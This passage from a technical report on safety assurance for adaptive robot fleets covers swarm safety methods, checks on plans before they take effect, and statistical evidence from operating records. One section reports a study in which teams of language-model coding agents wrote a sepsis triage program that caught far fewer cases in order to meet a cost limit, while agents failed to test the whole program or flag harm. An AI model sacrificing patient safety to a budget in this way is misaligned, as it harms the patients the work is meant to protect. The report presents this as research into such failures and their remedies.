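Under decentralised control, each robot acts on what it and its neighbours detect, so losing one robot or link matters less than it would under central control. But the limit of four robots may not appear in any robot's code, and inspecting one robot can't show that the fleet stays within the limit. The supplier has to run many robots together and measure what happens.

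Combining local and central control is usually better than relying on either alone. A function belongs on the robot if it has to work when the network fails, and in the fleet manager if it depends on a total that no single robot can observe. In the illustrative warehouse, each robot therefore stops for people on its own, while the fleet manager limits the traffic in an aisle. If two suppliers insist on separate fleet managers, a small shared program should keep the aisle's traffic count and grant or refuse entry.

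### The six stages of AERoS

Some fleets have no central planner at all. In a robot swarm, the behaviour of the group emerges from simple rules that each robot follows. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, note that the ISO standards for service and industrial robots cover individual robots but not hazards that emerge from a swarm. They adapt AMLAS, the guidance on machine learning described earlier, to emergent behaviour. Their example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at public events. AERoS has six stages:

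1. Scope. Engineers describe the robots, the surroundings and the group behaviour they want. They trace how a fault in one robot could spread through its neighbours, and then set safety requirements for the swarm as a whole.
2. Safety requirements. They turn these into measurable limits for performance, adaptability, human safety and the environment. Where relevant, they set separate limits for normal operation, partial failure and the worst case.
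3. Data. They specify the test conditions and what each robot can know. In the cloakroom, robots can exchange data only within 5 metres.
4. Behaviour. They write rules for the individual robots, or let software evolve them, and test whether the desired group behaviour follows.
5. Verification. They choose a method for each requirement. Simulation or physical tests suit wheel faults, while a probabilistic model suits the time that robots spend standing still.
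6. Deployment. They record how the real site may differ from the tests, and then test the complete swarm there with a way to shut all of it down.

Each stage of AERoS produces part of a GSN argument, and together the parts form the safety case. The method's main strength is that it starts with the whole swarm, since a team that starts with one robot may never write a requirement about crowding. But AERoS does not cover robots that learn, and it lacks a complete worked example.

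Some of the sample requirements would be hard to check. One allows fewer than one high-speed collision a day in normal operation. Another limits the increase in collisions to less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose all communication. If the normal rate were one a day, testers would need about 8 million days of operation with the fault, and as many without it, to detect a 0.1% increase reliably. An absolute limit on collisions during the fault would be much easier to check.

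Another requirement is that each trained person monitor 5 to 20 robots. The illustrative warehouse would then need 10 to 40 people, which might remove much of the reason for buying the robots.

### The cloakroom trials

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested two of the cloakroom requirements. The first is that no robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one may enter the amber zone around it. The second is that, at any time, fewer than 10% of the robots must be outside the delivery area and not have moved for more than 10 seconds.

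Five robots searched an arena 3.7 metres square for three carriers (platforms that hold the coats) and took them to a delivery area. They moved at random and avoided obstacles. The researchers ran 200-second trials in a simple simulation, in a detailed simulation with realistic physics, and with physical robots. They also built models from both simulations' data and checked about 55 properties with the PRISM model checker.

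| | Simple simulation | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| A robot in the red zone | 14 of 200 sampled moments | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| One robot in the amber zone | | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

All three methods showed that the swarm broke the fire-exit rule. This is not surprising, because the robots had no information about where the exit was. The researchers suggest marking it with a Bluetooth beacon and programming the robots to keep away.

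The method that needed the fewest resources found the violation but gave the shortest estimate of how long it lasted. The physical robots spent about 1.6 times as long in the red zone as the robots in the detailed simulation, although both ran the same code. Five physical trials are too few to estimate this ratio precisely. The cameras also lost track of robots, for example underneath carriers, and once had no position for a robot for 22.8 seconds. Even so, an operator should be cautious about using simulation to show that a violation is rare.

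Model checking did not remove this weakness. The researchers built the models from averaged simulation data, so behaviour that the simulation never produced could not appear in them.

The evidence on standing still is thinner, because the researchers checked that requirement only with data from the simple simulation, which showed violations. In a swarm of five robots, one stationary robot is 20% of the swarm, so the 10% limit allows none. In a fleet of 200, the same limit would allow 19, possibly all in one aisle. A percentage can therefore be too strict for a small fleet and too loose for a large one, so the warehouse case should limit the number of stationary robots in each aisle.

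In the model, robots also spent more time avoiding one another than searching, collecting or delivering. This could lead to a livelock, in which robots keep moving but make no progress, so a monitor that detects only stationary robots would miss it.

### Teams of language-model agents

The fleet managers described so far are not language models. Language models have entered warehouse management mainly as advisers. In October 2025, for example, Amazon announced Project Eluna, an AI agent that recommends ways for human managers to avoid bottlenecks. There is little public evidence that teams of such agents direct robots, trucks or drones in commercial service. Two recent studies of agent teams took place entirely in software, but they are relevant here because they deal with shared resources and divided responsibility.

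Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team in which one manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. All of them ran on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but catching 95% of the cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured how much safety the agents gave up to save money.

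With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from one agent, or from a team on another task, is therefore a poor predictor of how a team will behave.

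In the sepsis task, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice harm or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less of the gap in the news task. Mutual review and group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program. In the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 32 percentage points higher with this remedy than with the ordinary team.

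The experiments are more relevant to a supplier whose agents write the fleet manager's software, since they don't show how agents would direct robots from minute to minute. If each agent writes one module, none may test what happens when 200 robots use all the modules together. The supplier should make one agent or person responsible for that test, as the operator does for the modular safety case. All the models in the experiments came from Anthropic, so this remedy may work differently with other models.

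*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents that work for different people and compete for a shared resource with a single coordinator that served everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings. In the setting where researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams whose members could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result with Opus 5, against 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

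Communication did not always solve the problem. When agents placed group orders and bookings, the agent that completed the order had almost always been sent the relevant request, but the message was in its working context at that point in only 47–67% of cases. The researchers reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of the reruns, compared with 46% without the check. Letting only a lead agent complete the order hardly helped, although a lead had improved results in the computing task.

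Separate agents did better than a central coordinator in a clinic setting, where clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. An operator therefore has to test the arrangement it plans to use, because the study doesn't show that central control is always better.

The closest match in logistics would be a yard where agents for several haulage companies compete for the same loading docks. They might leave a dock idle or give it to a less urgent truck. But Paliskara and colleagues measured whether work was completed and requests were honoured, and none of their scenarios included a moving machine that could hit someone. A warehouse also differs because one operator can set priorities for the whole fleet, and its robots may have less than a second to react.

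If the illustrative operator let language-model agents choose routes, the safety case should treat them like the learned congestion model, as components that can't bypass the limits. Claim 3 would also need tests of the full team of agents. The service claim would need the same tests, because agents that all wait for one another can halt deliveries without breaking any safety rule.

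## Checking an adaptation before it takes effect

Software can check a new route before any robot follows it, whether the route comes from a congestion model, a team of language-model agents or a simple rule. RoboSAPIENS adds a phase for this check to the MAPE-K loop, between planning and execution. Sartaj and colleagues call the phase Legitimate and the extended loop MAPLE-K.

Suppose the fleet manager plans to relieve aisle 4 by sending six more robots through aisle 5. The Legitimate step checks this plan against the safety requirements, using the latest data on pickers and traffic. If the plan passes, the fleet manager sends out the routes. If it fails, planning starts again, and the system records the reason in the shared knowledge so that it doesn't immediately propose the same plan again. The check should not rely on the congestion model that produced the plan, because an error in that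 model could then both produce a bad plan and let it pass.

In *How RoboSapiens is building trustworthy self-adaptive robots for industry 5.0*, the Spanish robot maker PAL Robotics says it wants its robots to try out each change in a digital twin (a computer model of the robot and its surroundings), verify it there and only then apply it. The RoboSAPIENS project was still building this process into its robots when Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues published *Search-Based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025). CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists technology readiness level 4 (validation in a laboratory) as the furthest stage the project aims to reach.

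### Four ways to check a change

| Check | Time needed | What it covers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Milliseconds or less | Hazards that someone has turned into a rule | A rule is missing or too loose |
| Probabilistic model checking | Milliseconds for a small model, far longer for a large one | Every path through the model, however rare | The probabilities are wrong, or the model leaves something out |
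| Fast simulation | Minutes to hours | Queues, deadlocks and other interactions that are hard to write as rules | Rare events never come up, or the simulated floor differs from the real one |
| Human approval | Minutes to days | Unusual changes and facts that the software has no data on | Hurried people approve without looking |

Fixed limits, such as at most four robots in an aisle with a picker, come from the permitted adaptation range. The system should check every plan against these limits first, because the check takes almost no computation and removes the worst proposals.

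Probabilistic model checking uses a model that lists the states a system can be in and the probability of moving from one to another. The software calculates the chance of reaching a bad state by accounting for every path through the model rather than a sample. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), an overview of the method, describes robots whose control software repeats these calculations as their map changes. Choosing the model's level of detail is the hard part. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) notes that a model has to capture everything relevant and still be simple enough to check.

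In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a model checker calculates a lower and an upper bound on the worst case for each requirement, and the software accepts a plan only if the less favourable bound meets the requirement. If the bounds on a precursor rate were 0.00009 and 0.00011 an hour, a plan would fail against a limit of 0.0001 because the upper bound exceeds it. This rule is sensible, but the bounds cover only the imprecision of the calculation, so they don't protect against a wrong input.

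Simulation runs the model many times and counts how often something goes wrong. *AS2FM* (2025) applies this to robots that use the Robot Operating System. As the test problem grew, its run time increased linearly, while an exact tool's run time increased exponentially. However, simulation needs many runs to assess rare events. To show with 95% confidence that the warehouse has no more than one precursor event per 10,000 robot-hours, engineers would need about 30,000 simulated robot-hours with none. For 200 robots, that is 150 hours of operation, or an hour and a half at 100 times real speed. Simulation can therefore test a new routing rule overnight, but it is too slow to assess rare events while a traffic jam is forming.

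Human approval suits changes that are rare and can wait. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives a check four possible results: allow, restrict, deny or escalate. If fleet management software changes one setting a minute in each of ten aisles, it makes 600 changes an hour. If the check escalates 1% of them to a supervisor, the supervisor could review all six properly. At 10%, the supervisor would get one a minute and would soon approve them out of habit.

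### Choosing between two speeds

Suppose the operator fits the robots with a new sensor that detects people at 6 metres instead of 3. After a review, the safety manager adds two speed limits for aisles with pickers, 1.2 and 2.0 metres a second, but a probabilistic check must pass before each use. At 2.0 metres a second, a robot must be at least 4.56 metres from a picker walking towards it to stop in time. This is within the sensor's range, so both speeds satisfy the fixed rule on stopping distance.

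The probabilistic check asks how often that protection will fail. A precursor event follows if the robot doesn't detect the person, or if it detects the person but stops late, for example because its brakes are worn. The expected rate is:

*precursor events per robot-hour = encounters per hour × (probability that detection fails + probability that stopping is late)*

| | 1.2 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
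| Encounters with a person per robot-hour | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that detection fails | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Probability that stopping is late | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Precursor events per robot-hour | 0.000075 | 0.000525 |
| Result against the limit of 0.0001 | Pass | Fail |

Over 1.2 million robot-hours, a speed of 1.2 metres a second would produce about 90 precursor events a year, and 2.0 metres a second would produce 630. The limit is 120 a year, so the fleet manager may use the lower speed but not the higher one.

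In the weeks before Christmas, temporary staff join and encounters double to one an hour. The rate at 1.2 metres a second rises to 0.00015, so that speed now fails the check. It would fail at anything above 0.67 encounters an hour, only a third more than normal. At two an hour, detection failures alone would reach the limit. Slowing the robots would then not be enough, and the fleet manager would have to keep them away from the pickers.

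The operator also has to decide what period the limit applies to. If the peak lasts eight weeks, the yearly average is about 0.000087, which is within the limit. But the extra risk falls on the people who work during those eight weeks, many of them new to the building, so the check should use current conditions.

The check depends on its estimates. If nobody updates the encounter rate, the software will keep approving 1.2 metres a second throughout the peak, recording a pass each time, so the operator has to keep measuring encounters in service. The probability that detection fails is harder to establish, because 10,000 trials without a miss would still be consistent with a value of about 0.0003. At that value, 1.2 metres a second gives 0.0002 an hour and fails the check even in a normal week. Supporting a value of 0.00005 with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 trials without a miss.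 A supplier that enters its best guess will pass where one that enters a more cautious figure fails, so a reviewer should ask which of the two the supplier used.

### When the check runs out of time

A check that gives no answer has to count as a refusal, as it does in ENTRUST. In a warehouse, refusing a change normally means keeping the current setting, which is safe only if that setting still suits the conditions. A request to raise the speed limit in aisle 5 can wait, but if the fleet manager requests a lower limit because a picker has arrived, refusing it leaves the robots driving too fast.

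If the supplier has already shown that a setting is safe everywhere, such as a speed limit of 0.5 metres a second, the fleet manager should be able to apply it without a new check.

A system can also make a timeout less likely. The software in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* first checks whether the current plan still passes, which takes only one calculation, then tries the other plans in its library, and generates a new plan only if all of those fail. Calinescu and colleagues report that storing recent results and checking likely future configurations in advance made selecting a new configuration more than ten times faster in many scenarios. For example, a fleet manager could check during a quiet period whether aisle 5 could take the traffic from aisle 4.

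A check can also finish on time with a result that is already out of date. A picker can walk 14 metres in ten seconds, far enough to enter an aisle that was empty when the check began. The software should repeat the quick tests, such as whether the aisle is still empty, just before the change takes effect. If a result has changed, the approval no longer applies.

### Protection that adaptation cannot alter

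Even a good check will let some bad changes through. If 1 in 1,000 of the fleet's 3.6 million changes a year were unsafe and the check caught 95% of those, 180 would still reach the robots each year. Each robot therefore needs an independent protective layer. Claim 1 of the warehouse argument already covers a safety scanner, brakes and a safe-stop circuit. The layer also needs a speed limiter, which measures wheel speed and slows the robot if it exceeds a fixed maximum, whatever the fleet manager has commanded. The safe-stop circuit must also apply the brakes if the limiter fails.

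The settings belong in a separate controller that neither the fleet manager nor its weekly update can write to. They also have to match one another. A scanner area long enough for a robot moving at 1.2 metres a second may be too short at 2.0, so the limiter has to hold the robot to the speed engineers set the scanner up for.

This arrangement resembles the Simplex pattern, which *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes as an unverified advanced controller, a trusted fallback controller and the logic that switches between them. It makes the safety case much easier to write because the supplier needs to prove far less about the advanced controller. The supplier still has to show that the switch happens early enough and that the fallback works.

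Suppliers can easily count this layer twice. The probabilities of failed detection and late stopping in the speed example already account for the scanner and the brakes, so a supplier can't justify accepting 2.0 metres a second by saying that the scanner will catch any mistakes.

Simplex also assumes that a safe fallback exists. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* warns that there isn't always one, though its example is engineering design data. For moving machines, stopping can itself be hazardous. A robot that brakes hard may drop a tall load, and one that stops next to a burning charger may catch fire too.

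A truck travelling at 25 metres per second that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 12.5 seconds and 156 metres to stop. If it brakes in its lane, the traffic behind may hit it. To reach the shoulder, it needs steering, power and sensors that work for at least 12.5 seconds and don't depend on the part that has just failed. Its protective layer therefore has to be able to drive, which makes it much harder to verify than a brake circuit.

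A delivery drone can hover only until its battery runs low. If the nearest safe landing place is 60 seconds away when a fault occurs, the drone needs more than 60 seconds of charge left. The check before a route change should therefore reject any route that would leave the drone without enough charge to reach a landing place at some point along the way.

### Testing a robot with simulated people

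A check based on simulation needs difficult situations to simulate. In *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, to invent them. They tested PAL's TIAGo OMNI Base, a wheeled robot with two laser scanners, in a simulated warehouse with two people and five routes. The method works as follows:

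1. The model, GPT-4.1, receives a labelled map and a requirement to break. The three requirements were to avoid collisions, to move smoothly and to arrive without delay.
2. It describes a plausible scene, gives each person a task and a path, and checks that the paths are possible.
3. The simulator runs the scene with the robot in it.
4. The model receives the results and revises the paths, four times per scene, to make the violation worse.
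5. It then writes a new scene, with a record of the earlier ones to help it avoid repetition, until there are ten.

For comparison, the researchers used the same model without the feedback and the record. When the aim was to cause collisions, the full method reduced the robot's average distance to the nearest object from 2.0–3.7 metres to 0.4–1.5 metres, depending on the route. Collisions with people increased on all five routes, from 0.7 to 8.0 on one that passes very close to boxes but only from 1.2 to 1.3 on another. Delaying the robot was harder, with journey times rising by only 2–7%.

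Two other results matter when such scenes are used as a safety check. The written descriptions became more varied, but the movements in the simulator became less varied on every route when the search aimed for collisions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guided search covered fewer of the rare but potentially critical cases, some of which the unguided version found. Repeating a scene also gave different results. Over 30 runs of the most effective collision scenes, the number of collisions had a standard deviation of 5.6, so one run without a collision is poor evidence that a plan is safe.

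The distance measure is also weak because it averages over the whole journey, so it can be large even if the robot once passes within centimetres of somebody. A count of precursor events would be more useful to an operator. The robot did not yet have a MAPLE-K loop, so the study tested its ordinary navigation and not the Legitimate step.

Nylænder and colleagues looked for situations where a system ought to adapt. They searched for small changes to a ship's planned route that would make it steer erratically, so that engineers can later test whether the ship picks a suitable response. They tried this on three simulated vessels, and the best search method differed between vessels.

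### Testing the tests

Mutation analysis helps to show whether a robot passes all its tests because it is safe or because the tests are too easy. Engineers damage the software on purpose and count how often the tests reveal the damage. *UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea to the neural networks that robots use to detect objects. It randomly switched off single units or whole blocks of a network while it was running, at nine rates from 10% to 50%. The networks came from three robots: one that removes stickers from laptops, one that takes laptops apart, and PAL's TIAGo Pro, which detects faces.

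The traditional score is the share of damaged versions of a network that a set of test images exposes. For the face detectors it was 100% for all three sets of images, so it couldn't show which set was best. The researchers then measured the share of faces found by the original network that the damaged versions missed, and this differed between the sets. For the standard face detector, it was 50% in images with one to three faces, 32% with four to nine, and 19% with ten or more.

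Damaged versions of the dismantling robot's screw detector missed almost no screws in 25 photographs taken in normal light. In 125 photographs taken at varying exposures, every damaged version could be identified by the screws it missed, although only 0.6% of screws were missed overall. The larger number of photographs may explain part of the difference. Even so, a supplier that runs all its detection trials under bright warehouse lights could easily overlook a weak detector.

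A high score shows that a test set detects this kind of random damage, which may not resemble the faults that occur in service. Lu and colleagues also tested only image detectors, not adaptations, and used public photographs for the face detector. But an operator could apply the same idea to the Legitimate step. Engineers would plant 50 plans known to be unsafe, such as a fifth robot in a picker's aisle or a route across an exit, and count how many the check rejects. If two get through, the engineers know which rules to repair. Even if the check rejects all 50, it may miss hazards that nobody thought to plant.

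### From the simulator to the warehouse floor

A plan that is safe in simulation may not be safe on the warehouse floor. In the cloakroom trials described earlier, physical robots spent about 1.6 times as long in the forbidden zone as simulated ones. If the warehouse check underestimated the rate by the same factor, the actual rate at 1.2 metres a second would be 0.00012 instead of 0.000075, which would exceed the limit even though that speed passed the check.

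The supplier can narrow the gap by measuring the most important quantities at the site itself. Suppose the simulator assumes that robots brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, but they manage only 1.2 on a worn stretch of floor. At 2.0 metres per second, their stopping distance grows from 2.13 to 2.47 metres, so the simulator should use the lower braking rate wherever the floor is worn. Routes need the same care, because Wu and colleagues found that the effect of their scenes depended heavily on the route. On a straight route, their best and worst collision scenes did not differ significantly on any measure. Tests in a supplier's demonstration hall with wide, straight aisles would therefore be weak evidence about a crowded warehouse. The number of simulated people also matters, since two can't form the same kind of crowd as 60 pickers.

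Some differences between predictions and measurements will remain, so the software should keep comparing the two after it has approved a change. *D-World* (2026) does this for a robot with a gripper. Its software first tests each short sequence of actions in a digital twin. While the robot moves, the software compares its measured positions with the predicted ones and halts the motion if they differ too much. According to the paper, success in the twin carries over to the real scene only if the twin is accurate enough.

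The warehouse could use a slower version of the same rule. For example, the check might approve a new route because the simulator predicts at most eight robots in aisle 5 at once, and the fleet manager might then count eleven. The aisle is still within its limit of twelve, but the prediction was wrong. The fleet manager should therefore return to the previous routes, if they still pass the check, and an engineer should find out what caused the error before anyone relies on the simulator again.

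## Showing long-term reliability from operating records

Once the robots are in use, the operator can count events instead of predicting them. A year of records from the illustrative warehouse covers 1.2 million robot-hours, which is ample evidence for claims about frequent events but almost none for claims about very rare ones.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an event happens at a constant average rate of λ per robot-hour, and one event doesn't make another more likely. The probability of seeing none in *T* robot-hours is then e^(−λ*T*), which shrinks as the rate rises. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set the probability to 5%:

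e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ*T* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/*T*

With no events in *T* hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*T*. If the true rate were higher, *T* hours without an event would occur less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that the two kinds of confidence have very different meanings, although people base decisions on both.

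The warehouse's limit on precursor events, in which a robot passes too fast and too close to a person, is 1 per 10,000 robot-hours. Supporting a claim that the warehouse meets this limit takes 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 robot-hours without an event, or about nine days. The limit on deaths is 5 per 10 billion robot-hours, and supporting the same claim for it takes 6 billion robot-hours without a death, or 5,000 years.

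Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that some reliability requirements for safety-critical software are so strict that no feasible amount of failure-free testing can support them by itself. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that its fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles.

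Nine days is also the best case for the precursor limit. A fleet exactly at the limit would have about three events in that time, so a clean record is likely only if the true rate is far lower. If events do occur, the operator needs a longer record:

| Precursor events seen | 95% upper limit on the rate | Robot-hours needed to support the limit | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*T* | 30,000 | 9 days |
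| 1 | 4.7/*T* | 47,000 | 14 days |
| 2 | 6.3/*T* | 63,000 | 19 days |
| 5 | 10.5/*T* | 105,000 | 32 days |
| 10 | 17.0/*T* | 170,000 | 52 days |

Showing that a fleet meets its limit takes much longer when the fleet only just meets it. The calculation for robots at 1.2 metres a second predicted 0.000075 events an hour, three-quarters of the limit. At that rate the operator should expect to need about 450,000 robot-hours, or four and a half months, and to see about 34 events in that time. A supplier that wants a quick demonstration therefore has a reason to build in a wide margin.

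The operator should choose the period before it looks at the results. A fleet with twice the permitted rate has only a 0.25% chance of nine clean days in a row. But a year contains 40 such periods, and the chance that at least one is clean is about 9%.

### From close approaches to deaths

The illustrative case uses precursor events as evidence about deaths by assuming that at most 1 in 200,000 is fatal. Testing that ratio directly would take 600,000 precursor events without a death. At the permitted 120 events a year, that would again take 5,000 years. Counting close approaches therefore does not shorten the wait, and the evidence for the ratio has to come from another source.

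Splitting the ratio into steps makes part of it testable. Suppose the case includes the assumptions that 1 in 100 close approaches leads to contact and that 1 in 2,000 contacts is fatal. The operator can test the first assumption from its own records. Support for it would require 300 close approaches without contact, which would take two and a half years at the permitted rate. The second should not be tested this way, because it would require 6,000 contacts without a death. Engineers would instead have to support it by measuring impact forces on dummies, at the robots' real weights and speeds, and comparing those forces with injury data.

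Without such a link, a falling count can mislead. Developers of autonomous vehicles have long published the number of disengagements, occasions when a human driver takes over from the software. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue that treating this count as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it rewards companies for improving the count rather than the vehicle. Better software can also make drivers less alert, and so less likely to take over when they need to. Zhao and colleagues still consider the trend useful for planning tests.

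Similarly, warehouse pickers who learn that the robots always stop may step out closer in front of them. The robots are slower by then, so the count of fast close approaches stays low, but a brake failure at that distance would be worse than the assurance case assumes.

### What truck mileage can show

In federal crash statistics from the early 2020s, roughly 1.7 large trucks were in a fatal crash for every 100 million miles that large trucks drove. To show with 95% confidence that driverless trucks are no worse, a developer would need 3 ÷ (1.7 × 10⁻⁸), or about 176 million miles, without a fatal crash.

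Aurora's total of 440,000 miles by June 2026 is a quarter of 1% of that. Even if all those miles were driverless and free of fatal crashes, the upper limit on the rate would be about 680 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, 400 times the rate for ordinary trucks. Trucks with average human drivers would also cover 440,000 miles without a fatal crash more than 99% of the time, so Aurora's mileage is almost no evidence either way about its fatal crash rate.

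The record is slightly more informative about crashes in general. Large trucks are in roughly 1.5 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a developer could show that its trucks are no worse after about 2 million crash-free miles. Even 440,000 crash-free miles would be too few, because ordinary trucks would average fewer than one such crash over that distance.

A fair comparison uses the same kinds of crashes and roads on both sides. Federal statistics include crashes that someone else caused, so a developer that counts only collisions it attributes to its own driving system will look better than it should. Highways have fewer fatal crashes per mile than other roads, so the fair target for driverless trucks on highways is stricter than the national average and takes more miles to support.

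Aurora had passed 100,000 driverless miles by its third-quarter review in 2025, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*, so the later total implies about 40,000 miles a month since then. At that pace, 176 million miles would take more than 300 years. But the fleet may grow. The freight carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 Aurora-powered vehicles, as Paxton reports. Roush, which produces the trucks, aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). A thousand trucks that each drove 100,000 miles a year would cover 176 million miles in about 21 months.

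They would have to do so without major changes, which is unlikely. Aurora's 440,000 miles came before it launched its second-generation trucks in July 2026. The old miles can still count as some evidence if Aurora can show that the new trucks are no worse, but simply adding the old and new totals would assume what the case has to prove.

### Combining records with earlier evidence

The 3/*T* bound leaves out everything the supplier learned before operation, such as the results of braking tests and formal verification. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge by starting from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updating it with the operating record. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed, so some of the probabilities are guesses. When the record contains few failures or none, those guesses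 can determine the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids this by asking the assessor only for what the evidence supports, and then using the least favourable prior that fits. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with the same fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used:

1. State the earlier evidence. The assessor is 90% confident that a self-driving car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, with at most 1.09 fatalities per 10 billion miles. This confidence might come from a simple backup system that engineers have verified thoroughly.
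2. State the claim. The car is at least as safe as a human driver, with at most 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, and the assessor wants to be 95% sure of it.
3. Find the least favourable prior. The 90% goes on the worst rate that still meets the goal, exactly 1.09 per 10 billion. The other 10% goes just above the human rate, because a car that only just fails the claim is the hardest to expose.
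4. Update with the record. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1. After *n* miles without a fatality, they are 9 × e^(1.08 × 10⁻⁸ × *n*).
5. Solve for *n*. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so *n* = ln(19/9) ÷ (1.08 × 10⁻⁸), or about 69 million miles.

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that the classical method requires. With a prior confidence of only 10%, however, CBI requires 476 million miles. The two methods require roughly the same mileage when the prior confidence is about 50%. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no miles, because the prior confidence already meets the target. A reviewer should therefore spend at least as much time examining the basis for the prior confidence as checking the mileage.

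After one fatality, the car would need about 1.6 billion miles in total to restore 95% confidence, under the same assumptions and with a lowest possible rate of 1 fatality in a quadrillion miles. The least favourable prior is now one in which a good car almost never kills anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that this car is not a good one. CBI also can't support a rate better than the goal in step 1, however long the clean record, because the assessor offered no evidence about better rates.

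For trucks, 90% prior confidence in a hundredfold margin would reduce the 176 million miles to about 44 million. A thousand trucks could cover that in under six months, so CBI may be useful there. In the warehouse, the same prior would cut the time needed for the death limit from 5,000 years to about 1,260, so the operator still has to rely mainly on the design, the protective functions and the tests.

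The least favourable prior also depends on the quantity being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the lowest probability that a system will run without failure for a given future period. The prior that gives this probability differs from the one that gives the lowest confidence in a failure rate.

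An assessor who reuses a prior that was conservative for one calculation can easily get an optimistic result in another. Suppose a supplier is 90% confident that its chargers practically never start a fire, and the warehouse has gone a year without one. The most conservative prior for testing the claim "at most one fire in ten years" puts the remaining 10% on a rate just above that limit. If the operator uses the same prior to predict next year, the chance of a fire is 0.9%. The most conservative prior for the prediction instead puts the 10% on about one fire every 17 months, a rate high enough to make a fire soon likely but low enough that one year without a fire doesn't rule it out. That prior gives a 2.6% chance, three times as high.

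### When the tests are not independent

All these calculations assume that each hour or mile is an independent test. Nine days of warehouse traffic may not meet that assumption. If the 200 robots use the same map and software version during a quiet week in February, many of their hours repeat the same easy test.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends CBI to an assessor who doubts that tests are independent. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the tests are independent, every success increases confidence. If the assessor allows some chance that one result makes the same result more likely next time, confidence first rises and then falls, even though the system never fails.

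A long clean record has two possible explanations. Either the system is very reliable, or something else is producing the successes, such as easy test cases or a fault in the software that should detect failures. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests. Under the second explanation, the chance of a clean record doesn't fall as the tests continue, so that explanation eventually becomes the more probable one.

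Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken a reliability claim. After 100,000 successful tests, the 99% upper limit on the failure probability was 0.000047 when the assessor assumed independence. When the assessor assigned a 0.35% prior probability to positive correlation between the tests, the limit rose to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

Two things can prevent the decline. First, if the system is simple enough that it might contain no faults, a clean record of any length remains plausible, so confidence keeps rising but levels off. With 70% confidence that the system is free of faults and a 10% doubt about correlation, confidence in the system can never exceed about 87.5%. This argument doesn't apply to a learned perception system, but perhaps it does to a brake circuit. Second, a few isolated failures early in a long record can let confidence approach certainty,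 because perfectly correlated tests would have all succeeded or all failed. These failures also show that failure detection works, but each one greatly increases the amount of testing required.

An assessor doesn't have to accept these worst cases if they can rule out the pessimistic explanations behind them. In the warehouse, the operator could stage known events to check that the software counts them in the log, e.g. by having an engineer send a robot past a dummy at 0.7 metres a second. The operator should also collect records across different shifts, aisles and traffic levels. When events arrive in bursts, as they might during a network fault, every event counts towards the limit, but 20 events in one hour are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20.

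### When the log leaves out the type of failure

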